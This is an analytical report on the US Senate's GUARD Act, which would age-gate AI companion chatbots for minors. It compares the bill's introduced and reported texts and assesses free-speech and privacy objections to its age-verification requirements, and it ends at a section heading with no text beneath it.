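# Free-speech and privacy objections to the GUARD Act's age checks for AI chatbots

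## The bill, the committee vote and the two texts

The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, S. 3062, is a US Senate bill that would bar people under 18 from AI companions. These are chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a continuing character in the user's life. Companies that offer them would have to verify that each user is an adult, and a typed-in birth date would not be enough. The bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal offences for companies whose chatbots draw minors into sexual exchanges or push them towards suicide or violence.

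Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on October 28, 2025. His office announced the first cosponsors, Richard Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy, in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Seven more senators had joined by December 10, according to its later release, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). By May 2026 the bill had 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans, ranging from Mike Lee and Tom Cotton on the right to Sheldon Whitehouse and Kirsten Gillibrand on the left.

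Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended Hawley's press conference in October. Some had already told their stories to Congress. In September 2025 Megan Garcia testified at a hearing on harm from chatbots, held by the Judiciary Committee's panel on crime and counterterrorism. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. K-12 Dive, an education news site, quotes her as saying he "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots". The death of Adam Raine, who killed himself in April 2025, aged 16, also comes up often in the debate. He had been talking obsessively with ChatGPT, and his parents say the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

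Setzer used Character.AI, which is what people usually mean by a companion chatbot, while Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. A law limited to companions plainly covers Setzer's case. It covers Raine's only if its definition of a companion is broad enough to include ChatGPT, and that definition is one of the things that changed between October and April.

### The vote and the substitute

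The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, after replacing the text that Hawley had filed. At the markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, members adopted a substitute amendment, which strikes everything after the opening formula and inserts a new text. Senator Chuck Grassley reported the bill to the full Senate in that form on May 11.

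S. 3062 therefore has two versions. The introduced text dates from October 28, 2025, and the reported text is the substitute. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), shows the introduced text struck through, followed by the reported text. The committee also posted Hawley's draft of the substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which differs from the reported text only in small corrections such as a repaired cross-reference.

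Apart from slight changes of wording, both versions define an AI chatbot as software that takes open-ended input and gives responses that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes tools that give only contextualised replies and cannot respond on topics beyond a narrow purpose. The two texts differ mainly in how they use that definition.

| | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
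| Who must pass an age check | Everyone who uses an AI chatbot | Everyone who uses an AI companion |
| What counts as an AI companion | A chatbot with adaptive, human-like responses whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic talk or other emotional interaction | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either (a) persistently suggests affection or attachment, or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or (b) has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
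| Which companies | Anyone who owns, operates or makes available a chatbot to people in the United States | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to end consumers |
| Accepted proof | Government ID, or another commercially reasonable method that reliably and accurately identifies adults and keeps minors out of companions | Government ID or other documented ID; age information from a bank, operating-system or app-store account that derives from such ID; or any other commercially reasonable method that can determine adulthood |
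| Proof that is not enough | The user's own statement or birth date; an internet address or device shared with a known adult | Essentially the same |
| Existing accounts | Frozen on the day the law takes effect, until the user verifies their age | Frozen in the same way, but only for AI companions |
| Re-checks | Periodic review of verified accounts | Periodic re-verification of companion accounts |
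| "Not human" disclosure | Every chatbot, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | Every chatbot, at the start of each conversation |
| "Not a licensed professional" disclosure | Every chatbot, at the start and at regular intervals | The same |
| Sexual-content offence | Offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting or encouraging minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that actually engages minors in such conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them |
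| Self-harm and violence offence | Offering a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors into suicide, self-injury, imminent unlawful violence or homicide |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 per offence or violation | $250,000 per offence or violation |
| Exception for parental consent | None | None |

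The top row matters most for the free-speech debate. Under the introduced text, an adult who wanted to ask a general-purpose chatbot about a tax form would have had to open an account and prove their age first. A teenager who did the same could still have used the chatbot, because the ban on minors applied only to companions. Under the reported text, neither of them needs an account or a check unless the chatbot is a companion. An existing companion account stays frozen until its owner proves they are an adult, so an adult who cannot or will not do so loses access along with the minors.

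The reported text narrows only part of the bill. The disclosures and criminal offences still apply to every AI chatbot. The long title still describes a bill to require "artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures", which matches the scope of the introduced text, not the reported one.

The new definition of a companion is narrower in most respects, but it depends on what a chatbot does rather than what it was designed to do. The introduced text defined a chatbot as a companion if its maker had designed it to encourage or facilitate a simulated relationship. Under the reported text, an assistant that in practice simulates an emotional interaction with a user who confides in it could count as a companion even if the company never intended it to be one.

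The substitute gives companies more ways to verify age. The introduced text named only government ID, though a general clause allowed other reliable methods, and it required a company to put every user through every method it had adopted. The reported text drops that requirement, so a company can offer its users a choice, and sets a standard of "reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult. It also adds methods that rely on banks, operating systems and app stores, all of which depend on an identity document that the user has shown to someone at some point.

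Both texts limit how companies handle age-check data. A company may collect only the minimum it needs, must encrypt the data in transit, may keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and may not share or sell it. The reported text puts the same duties on outside firms that run the checks. It also forbids companies to hire firms with close ties to foreign states listed in defence law.

The reported text narrows the criminal offences and raises the maximum fine to $250,000. Under the introduced text, a company could have been fined because its chatbot posed a risk of soliciting a minor, even if no such conversation had taken place. Under the reported text, the chatbot must actually engage in the prohibited conduct. Both versions require that the company know of the risk or conduct, or recklessly disregard it. The $250,000 maximum also applies separately to civil violations of the age-check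 and disclosure rules. Both texts leave civil penalties to the US Attorney General and let a state attorney general go to court only for an order to stop a violation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, is therefore not quite right to say that both federal and state officials would enforce the higher fines. The reported text also limits federal enforcement by dropping an express subpoena power and barring the US Attorney General from writing regulations that add requirements the Act does not expressly authorise.

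Neither the original bill nor the substitute lets a parent consent to a child's use of an AI companion or register an account for the child. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raises this objection in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. If the storyteller keeps up a persona and simulates a relationship, the reported text would bar the child from using it even if the parent approves.

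### When the substitute became public

The committee adopted the substitute during the markup and released it afterwards, according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. The first version of Roll Call's story, Mollenkamp's *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, described the bill's earlier terms on April 30: age checks for chatbot providers in general, a $100,000 penalty and a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. The updated version reports that the age checks now apply only to companion chatbots and that the penalty is $250,000.

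The statement Hawley's office released on the day of the vote, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), lists the ban on companions for minors, the disclosures and the criminal penalties. It mentions neither the age checks nor the change of text. EFF had published an analysis of the narrowed bill by about May 8, and the technology blog Techdirt ran the same analysis on May 14 as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026). So the substitute became public after the April 30 markup and no later than about May 8, before the official print on May 11.

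Three critics' objections have shaped much of the debate. Jibran Ludwig of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, issued a statement against the bill on April 29, the day before the vote. Elizabeth Nolan Brown criticised it in the libertarian magazine *Reason* on May 4, and John Coleman did so in RealClearPolitics, a political news and opinion site, on May 8. All three object that the age checks would end anonymous use of chatbots and burden lawful speech.

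Ludwig must have been describing the introduced text. The substitute came out while Brown and Coleman were writing, so timing doesn't show which version they were describing, and each of their claims needs checking against both.

Many others kept describing the introduced text after the committee had replaced it. Nazzaro, reporting on the vote, quoted Ashkhen Kazaryan of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, who objected to age verification for "any American who wishes to interact with an AI chatbot". A week later, Medill News Service, run by Northwestern University's journalism school, wrote that all chatbots would have to verify ages, and put the vote on April 29. K-12 Dive and The Record both gave the old $100,000 figure. The Record also said users would have to prove their age every time they talk to a companion, but both texts require only periodic checks. Supporters made the same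 mistake. In early September, VoterVoice's campaign page for the bill, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, still described age checks "before access to AI chatbots".

### Senators who voted yes with reservations

The committee vote was 22–0, but at least one senator had reservations. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but told the committee that he had "questions and concerns" about what the age checks would mean for data privacy and security, and he asked to keep working on that section. His concern is close to the one that privacy groups raise, and the data rules in the substitute had evidently not resolved it.

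Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had introduced his own chatbot bill two days earlier, voted yes but immediately called for changes to the ban on minors, Medill News Service reported, because he thinks some chatbots are good for children. He cited the Alpha School in Texas, which he said had "produced extraordinary results using AI with kids".

Hawley told the committee that the bill would not affect schools that use chatbots for education, according to K-12 Dive, though it is unclear from the report whether he was replying directly to Cruz. Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that Hawley also said the bill does not ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer children age-appropriate products. Hawley called the approach "very modest" and said that he and his cosponsors could have gone a lot broader, and that at times he thought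 they should have.

How far that answer holds depends on the product. Neither text exempts schools, although Washington and Oregon did so in the AI companion laws they passed this year. A plain tutoring program is not a companion under the reported text, and a tool supplied only to schools may not be covered at all, since the bill applies to chatbots "publicly available to end consumers". A tutor with a name, a personality and a memory of the pupil is harder to classify. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, described tutors that take on a persona as a "gray area" for bills of this kind. Hawley's assurance would be more likely to bind a court if Congress wrote it into the bill.

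Blumenthal told his colleagues to expect "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and much talk about the First Amendment. Other members conceded that final passage will be difficult, as Whitford reported in *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use* (2026).

### Where the bill stands

The bill has been on the Senate's legislative calendar as Calendar No. 406 since May 11, 2026, and Congress Docket's *S. 3062 GUARD Act* records no later step. The full Senate can debate a bill once it is on the calendar, but no one is required to schedule it, and that decision lies mainly with the majority leader, John Thune. Hawley has demanded that Thune hold an immediate vote and has threatened to force one, according to Fox News. The supporters' campaign page still listed the bill as awaiting floor action in early September, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it as of December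 2026.

The House has its own version, H.R. 8623. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it on April 30, the day of the Senate committee vote. Congress Docket's *H.R. 8623 GUARD Act* shows that House leaders sent it to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and lists no later action.

The wider politics have not helped the bill's chances. By August the House had passed a separate package of online-safety bills that several senators called "toothless", and a Senate committee had advanced four other proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).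 If both chambers have not passed the same text by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again in the new Congress. Both texts take effect 180 days after enactment, which would give most companies that long to prepare.

### How a US court tests a speech law

Courts cannot rule on the GUARD Act unless it becomes law, so the free-speech objections are predictions about how judges would treat it.

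The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech", but courts uphold some laws that affect speech. They first decide how closely to examine the law, which depends largely on whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a town's sign code was content-based because it set different rules for political signs, ideological signs and signs pointing the way to an event. A limit on the volume of concerts in a park is content-neutral because it applies whatever the band is playing.

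A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so, and few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law that burdens speech normally faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. The law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If a law does not burden protected speech, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it.

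If parental-control software protected children about as well as an age check while burdening adults less, the outcome could depend on which test a court applied. Under strict scrutiny, the availability of that less restrictive option could be enough to strike down the age check. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court might uphold the age check, because Congress only has to avoid methods that are far more restrictive than necessary. This is why lawyers on both sides put so much effort into arguing over the choice of test.

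The GUARD Act seems to have been drafted with strict scrutiny in mind. Both texts include a formal finding that protecting children from AI chatbots is "a compelling governmental interest", the exact phrase used in that test. Judges give such findings some weight but decide the question themselves. The finding also does not show that age checks are the least restrictive way to serve that interest.

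A company or user can bring an as-applied challenge, which asks a court to stop the government from enforcing a law against that party. A facial challenge asks the court to strike the law down in general, and is harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone bringing a facial challenge on speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. It sent two cases about social media laws back to the lower courts because they had not made that comparison. The reported text adds a severability clause, which the introduced text lacked, so that the disclosures and the criminal offences could remain in force if a court struck down the age checks.

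Most of the court decisions that people cite about age-check laws are interim orders. A challenger usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from enforcing a law while the case continues. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and where the balance of hardship and the public interest lie. The judge is predicting the outcome, often before either side has gathered much evidence, and the final judgment can be different. An appeals court can also suspend the injunction without finally deciding whether the law is constitutional. NetChoice, a technology trade group that opposes the GUARD Act, has sued over age-verification laws in several states and has won some of those cases "at least temporarily", according to Roll Call. A report that a court has "blocked" such a law may mean only that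 the state can't enforce it while the case continues.

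## Whether the checks would reach every chatbot user

The day before the committee vote, Jibran Ludwig called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks" in Fight for the Future's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026). The argument has three premises: most of the sites people use now contain a chatbot, the bill covers anyone who makes a chatbot available, and everyone it covers must check every user's age. If all three were true, people could do very little online without first proving their age.

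### Testing the argument against both texts

Fight for the Future says the checks would reach every social media platform and the website of any company with a customer-service chatbot, but it does not count the websites. The bill as introduced lends this some support, since its first finding is that chatbots "are increasingly being deployed on social media platforms and in consumer applications".

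Whether a customer-service bot is legally a chatbot depends on the exception for narrow-purpose tools that give only "contextualized replies". Neither text explains that phrase. Both define a chatbot as software with "adaptive or context-responsive output", which sounds much the same, so the exception depends mostly on how narrow the tool's purpose is. A returns bot that can only look up orders should qualify. A shop's bot that runs on a general language model, with instructions to stick to orders, may not, because customers can sometimes get it to discuss other subjects. *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread* (Brown, 2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who mention AI tools that help customise a burrito and can perhaps write code as well. Fight for the Future concedes in a footnote that the drafters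 seem to have meant to exclude customer-service bots, but argues that the wording fails to do so, which is a fair reading for bots that can discuss other subjects.

The statement stretches the bill's meaning most when it says that internet service providers and "anyone who runs a blog with a comment section" would have to check IDs. *The Hidden Costs and Data Vulnerabilities of the GUARD Act*, a critique from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry policy blog, gives the same two examples. Neither explains why a comment section would count as a chatbot. The most likely basis is the bill's definition of a chatbot, which does not mention machine-written text. Under the introduced text, a chatbot is a service that accepts open-ended input and produces "new expressive content or responses" that its operator did not fully determine in advance. A lawyer could argue, with some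 strain, that a page of readers' comments fits that definition.

A court would probably refuse to read the definition as covering comment sections. Congress is defining the term "artificial intelligence chatbot", and judges can consider a term's ordinary meaning when they interpret its definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court would not let prosecutors treat an irritant that a woman had spread on a rival's door knob as a "chemical weapon", although the statute's definition seemed to cover it. The reported text makes the comment-section reading even harder to defend, because it requires the software itself to generate the responses. An internet provider that offers its own chatbot would have duties under either text, but one that only carries traffic to other companies' chatbots does not obviously make anything available except a connection.

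The introduced text requires every chatbot provider to check each person "accessing an artificial intelligence chatbot", so a shopper who never opened the chat window would not need a check. Fight for the Future goes further than the bill when it says the checks would fall on anyone with an account on a platform that has a chatbot, and imagines a government ID attached to "every page view and comment". Search engines are a harder case because an AI summary often appears above the results whether or not the user wants it. A search company would have to check every searcher or show summaries only to people who had passed a check.

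The argument fails at this step under the reported text, which requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. The definition of a chatbot is still about as broad as before, and the bill still covers any person who offers one to the public. Ludwig's conclusion is roughly right about chatbots under the introduced text, though not about whole websites. Under the reported text, it would follow only if most chatbots turned out to be companions.

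### Which text the critics were describing

Brown repeated Ludwig's phrase in *Reason* four days after the vote, in an article that describes the bill almost entirely as it was introduced. Brown quotes the old definition of a companion and concludes that any chatbot with a friendly tone would qualify. The article also says that every chatbot user would need an account and an age check, that chatbots would have to announce every 30 minutes that they are not human, and that a company could commit a crime because its chatbot "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual talk. The committee had dropped or narrowed each of these provisions. The article's $250,000 maximum fine, which the magazine added in a correction, comes from the reported text.

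Brown's complaint that parents get no say applies to both texts. So does the objection to the rule that a chatbot may not "directly or indirectly" represent itself as a licensed professional. Brown fears officials could use that rule against any chatbot that gives authoritative advice.

The Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine, made a similar case in an undated backgrounder, *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. It describes identity verification for "every American chatbot user", 30-minute notices, fines of up to $100,000 and criminal liability for designing or developing a chatbot as well as offering one, all of which match the introduced text. Huddleston was also describing that text when she told Medill News Service, after the markup, that everyone who uses a chatbot would have to pass an age check.

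These accounts are out of date for S. 3062, but they fit the House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8623, repeats the introduced Senate text's definitions, account requirement, age checks, 30-minute notices and $100,000 fines almost word for word. Its sponsors filed it on the day the Senate committee abandoned that wording. VoterVoice's campaign page supports both bills, but its line about age checks before access to chatbots is accurate only for the House bill.

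A pending bill would therefore still require checks for every chatbot user. If the House passed its version and the Senate passed the reported text, the two chambers would have to agree on one text and could choose either bill's scope. Valerie Foushee, the House bill's Democratic sponsor, seems to want still wider restrictions. In her office's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), she says people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots", although her bill bars them only from companions.

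EFF changed its analysis when the bill's text changed. Soon after Hawley filed the bill, EFF described it as an age-gating mandate for "nearly every public-facing AI chatbot", citing Google's search summaries and the research tool Perplexity as examples. In the week of the vote, it published *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI*, which warned that a student could lose help with algebra and a teenager returning a product could lose access to the shop's chat. The introduced text required neither result, since it let minors use any chatbot that was not a companion. EFF predicted both because it expected companies to be cautious. It reasoned that a homework helper that says "good question" might count as encouraging interpersonal interaction, and that a company facing large fines would rather block teenagers than argue the point in court.

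After the vote, EFF acknowledged that the substitute addressed "some of the broadest concerns", including the one about search engines. It continued to object to the age checks and argued that the new definition of a companion was still unclear in borderline cases. Its undated campaign page, *Tell Congress*, describes a bill that would make chatbots "verify every user's age", which is no longer true of the Senate version.

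### Which products count as companions

Under the reported definition, a chatbot is a companion only if it "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also show affection, engage with emotional disclosures or keep up a persona.

EFF's description of the narrowed test quotes the words about emotional disclosures and persistent personas but leaves out the opening condition. This omission makes the definition look broader than it is. The condition is itself ambiguous, because "sustained" clearly describes the relationship but may not describe the emotional interaction. If it does not, a single sympathetic exchange could be enough to meet the condition. The emotional-disclosure test also does not require the chatbot to show any affection. A comma in the U.S. Senate's posted draft of the substitute made that slightly clearer, but the grammar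 of the reported text leads to the same reading without it.

Suppose a customer complains furiously that a wedding dress has not arrived, and the shop's bot apologises and says it understands how upsetting this must be. EFF thinks such empathy could make the bot a companion. If the bot can discuss only orders, the narrow-purpose exception probably exempts it from the bill altogether. If it can discuss other things, the complaint might count as an emotional disclosure and the apology as a simulated emotional interaction, but only if one short exchange is enough. EFF points out that human service staff have long handled frustrated customers this way. A court could well treat the apology as ordinary courtesy, and the bot is probably not a companion.

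A search assistant that answers each query separately is less likely to be covered, because it has no persona and builds no relationship with the user. It does not qualify for the narrow-purpose exception, though, because it can respond on any subject.

General-purpose chatbots with a memory are much harder to classify, and their classification matters far more because so many people use them. A man going through a divorce might tell one about the court hearings and later about his trouble sleeping. The chatbot responds with sympathy and asks the following week how the custody meeting went. He has made emotional disclosures and the chatbot has engaged with them for weeks, so it may meet even the stricter reading of "sustained". The company would answer that it built an assistant, that a good answer to a distressed person includes some sympathy, and that Congress was aiming at artificial friends.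 That argument is weaker under the reported text, because the company's intentions no longer determine whether the chatbot is covered.

People disagree about whether the bill should cover general-purpose chatbots. Medill News Service reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but neither text names a product or exempts general assistants. Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future, a group that supports the House bill, says in the announcement from Foushee's office that one chatbot can be tutor, confidant, therapist and companion "simultaneously", and that this breadth makes safeguards more necessary. On that view, it would make little sense to exempt assistants like ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, because they also help with other tasks.

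If a court agreed, the age check would apply to the man with the divorce and also to someone who used the same assistant only to fix spreadsheets. The definition applies to a chatbot as a whole rather than to individual conversations, and the company must require an account and an age check from "each individual accessing" a companion. The reported text could therefore bring back something close to universal checks on the largest chatbots without amendment. A company might try to avoid that by moving memory and emotional conversation into a separate mode for verified adults, but the bill does not make clear whether that mode would count as a separate chatbot.

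Role-play characters on an app such as Character.AI are the clearest case for coverage because they keep a name and personality, present themselves as fictional characters and carry on a relationship with the user. A detective who narrates a mystery game is also a persistent fictional character, but the game meets the definition only if the detective also simulates a relationship or emotional interaction with the player.

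Whether a language tutor counts as a companion depends on its design. An app that drills verbs is not a companion. One that offers conversation practice with "Sofía", who runs a café in Madrid and remembers that the learner's sister is getting married, has a persistent fictional character and something like a friendship. It probably cannot use the narrow-purpose exception either, because conversation practice has to cover everyday life. Huddleston and Londoño worried that the bill would stop teenagers practising a foreign language with a chatbot. Under the reported text, that could still happen with a tutor like Sofía, and a parent's permission would not prevent it.

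A blog's comment section meets no part of the test. But a blogger who added an AI character that befriended regular readers would be offering a companion. The blogger would have to verify those readers' ages, as a large company would, because neither text exempts small operators.

### What liability would encourage

Hawley told the committee the bill was a "targeted, tailored effort", according to Duball. That reasonably describes the age checks in the reported text, but the criminal offences apply to every chatbot the public can use. Those offences give companies a reason to find out which users are minors even where the bill does not require age checks.

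The incentive to check ages is strongest for a general chatbot that writes erotic fiction for adults. Its provider commits an offence if it knows, or recklessly disregards, that the chatbot also writes such fiction for minors. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A provider that had no idea how many of its users were 15 would find it hard to deny recklessness. It could check everyone's age, stop the chatbot from writing erotica for anyone, or restrict accounts that seem to belong to minors by using age estimation, which infers a likely age from a user's face, voice or behaviour. The reported text sets no standard for checks on chatbots that are not companions, so the provider could choose a lighter method than the bill demands for companions.

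A company whose coding assistant never produces sexual material faces much less legal risk from this offence. Age checks are also a poor way to avoid liability under the offence that covers suicide and violence. A company has good reason to stop its chatbot encouraging suicide whatever the user's age, and a safeguard that applies to everyone would protect minors without identifying them.

A company that checked ages could still be prosecuted. The Reason Foundation objects that the bill has no safe harbour (a rule protecting companies that have taken specified precautions), and the reported text does not add one. Evidence of careful age checks would help a company show that it had not been reckless, but the company would also learn from the checks which accounts belonged to minors. If its safeguards then failed, it would be harder for the company to deny knowing that minors were involved.

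Uncertainty about the companion definition could also lead a cautious company to check every user. A company that wrongly decides its assistant is not a companion faces civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. The reported text has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each unchecked account as one, penalties for 1,000 accounts could reach $250 million.

A company might also change its product instead of checking ages. EFF expects that smaller developers in particular may block younger users, disable conversational features or abandon some tools. The Disruptive Competition Project predicts that companies will limit what their products can do until litigation settles what the terms mean. A company that removes a persona and long-term memory from its chatbot can take it out of the companion category without asking anyone for ID. Adults would lose features, which would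 itself burden speech, but they would not face an age check. A company that blocks minors, however, can't do so reliably without telling them apart from adults, which generally means checking adults too.

Brown also predicts that companies might train their chatbots to avoid discussing contraception and sexual orientation with everyone, because the introduced text punished even the risk of sexual talk with minors. The reported text weakens that argument, since an explanation of how condoms work is not an erotic description. A cautious company could still block more than the law requires.

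### Whether checks spread to other uses

The fifth section of the introduced text openly required an age check for every chatbot user, so the Trojan horse image fits it poorly. Ludwig leaves the sponsors' motives open, calling the bill "malicious or careless". The image fits the reported text better, as a prediction that checks required for AI companions will later spread to other services.

Some evidence suggests that age-check laws spread from one kind of service to the next. ITIF notes that existing laws have mostly dealt with adult websites and social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, another ITIF publication, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are now reusing their approach to social media for chatbots, and counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. That count includes chatbot safety bills without age checks. The pattern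 shows that lawmakers copy one another, not that a system built for one purpose has quietly taken on another. Extending a requirement to a new kind of service normally takes a new law, which opponents can fight in the legislature and in court.

The reported text would make some of those later steps easier. It leaves in force any state law at least as protective of chatbot users, so a state could try to require checks for every chatbot. It also lets companion apps rely on ages that operating systems and app stores have already verified. If Apple and Google verified millions of ages for this purpose, other apps could request the same information at little extra cost, and a legislature could more easily require them to.

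Other provisions would make expansion harder. The bill limits the US Attorney General's rulemaking, so officials could not extend the checks to all chatbots by regulation, and its ban on sharing or selling age-check data would stop companies passing that data to other services. The bill's history is also evidence against the prediction, since the committee narrowed the checks from all chatbots to companions. EFF says lawmakers did so after criticism.

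Not all proposals before Congress depend on checking every user's age. Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would have companies create family accounts through which parents oversee their children's use, K-12 Dive reported. Ambrose recommends a "child flag" that parents can switch on in a device's settings. The device would then signal to apps and websites that its user is a minor, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that user. Adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag would not satisfy the GUARD Act's reported text, because a device without the flag might belong to an adult or to a child whose parents never switched it on.

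## Whether proving age means revealing identity

Under the reported text, an adult who wants to use an AI companion must prove they are over 18. Several critics think this amounts to proving who they are. Huddleston and Londoño (2026) wrote in *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids’ AI Use*, the day before the committee vote, that the check is "effectively not only age verification but identity verification". EFF similarly argues that the methods the narrowed bill accepts "are still tied to a user's real-world identity".

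Age verification relies on evidence such as an identity document or an account tied to one, while age estimation does not need such evidence. Both aim to establish that a user is an adult, whereas identity verification establishes who the user is. A bartender who glances at a driving licence is verifying age and will probably soon forget the name on it. A bar that scanned every licence and kept the scans would also have a list of its customers. Online checks can work either way, depending on who sees the document and what they keep.

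### Who learns what

The reported text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) names four kinds of proof and adds an open-ended fifth. The table shows what happens to the information under each one, using face estimation as the example of the fifth.

| Method | What the companion company learns | What others learn | What record can remain |
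|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Everything on the document if it runs the check itself; perhaps only "adult" if it hires a verifier | The verifier sees the document and often a selfie | Images or extracted details, until someone deletes them |
| Bank or card account | That the user is an adult, and sometimes a name or full birth date | The bank may learn which companion its customer uses, and when | The bank's log of the request and the company's note of the result |
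| Operating-system account | An age or an "adult" signal | The system's provider has seen the ID and may know which app asked | An age stored with the device account |
| App-store account | An age or an "adult" signal | The store or system provider has seen the ID, and the store knows which apps the person downloads | An age stored beside the download history |
| Face estimation | An estimated age, or only a pass or fail | A verifier sees the face, unless the phone does the analysis | Possibly nothing except the result |

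Uploading a document reveals the most about a user, although the check only needs to establish that the user is an adult. The user photographs a licence, and software reads the printed text and the barcode, which on US licences also holds personal details such as the name and address. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, explain that the software then looks for signs of editing and compares the barcode with the print. Many states' barcodes have no cryptographic signature, so the software often cannot be certain that a licence is genuine, and human reviewers look at the doubtful ones.

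Checking age through a bank avoids making a new copy of the ID, because the bank already has the customer's details. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) describe how the user logs in to the bank, which looks up the customer's age and sends it to whoever is running the check. But depending on the design, the bank may find out that the customer uses an AI companion, and it may send a full birth date when "over 18" would have been enough.

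If an operating system or app store checked users' ages, the AI companion company could learn very little about them. A user would show ID once to Apple or Google, for example, and the app would later check with that company whether the account holder is an adult. The age must come from an ID, so a birth date entered during phone setup does not count. Many people would have to hand over a document first, as they might under a Texas law on age checks in app stores.

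Whichever method it uses, the company must require an account and classify the account holder as an adult or a minor. Neither text requires a real name on the account. A user could choose a pseudonym and prove their age through their phone without revealing their identity to the company. The company could still learn who they are if they paid by card or told the companion where they worked.

Neither text creates a central database, and both forbid companies from sharing age-check data, so the Reason Foundation is wrong that the mandate "builds a national identity database of every chatbot user". A more realistic worry is that a few verifiers and phone companies would each hold a very large collection of this data.

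### The open-ended option

EFF's premise is correct for the four named methods, because each starts with an identity document. The fifth option, any other "commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult", does not mention ID.

The wording makes it hard to argue that the fifth option covers only methods based on ID. The bank, operating-system and app-store options each require age information "derived from a verified form of identification", but the drafters left those words out of the fifth. The reported text expressly rules out only a user's own statement of their age and technical clues such as a shared internet address. A court could still limit the fifth option to ID-based methods, because courts sometimes read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it.

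Estimating age from a photograph of the user's face is the most obvious way a company could check that someone is an adult without learning who they are. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from face recognition, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Estimation needs only one photograph and no name, and the operator can delete the image once the software has produced an age. If the software runs on the user's phone, the photograph never has to leave it.

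Some people would still object to face estimation. Lueks and colleagues do not regard it as generally privacy-friendly, because a face is sensitive data that the verifier usually did not have before, and outsiders usually cannot verify what the software does with it. In a large 2024 Australian survey they cite, only about 38% of adults were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print to prove their age, while two-thirds were comfortable showing an official ID card.

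A company that relied on face estimation would also have to show that the method gives "reasonable certainty", the standard in the reported text. The company would probably set the cut-off well above 18 and ask anyone who appeared younger than that for other proof, usually ID. EFF's premise is therefore wrong about what the bill requires of every adult, but nearly right for adults who look young.

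### How a cryptographic proof works

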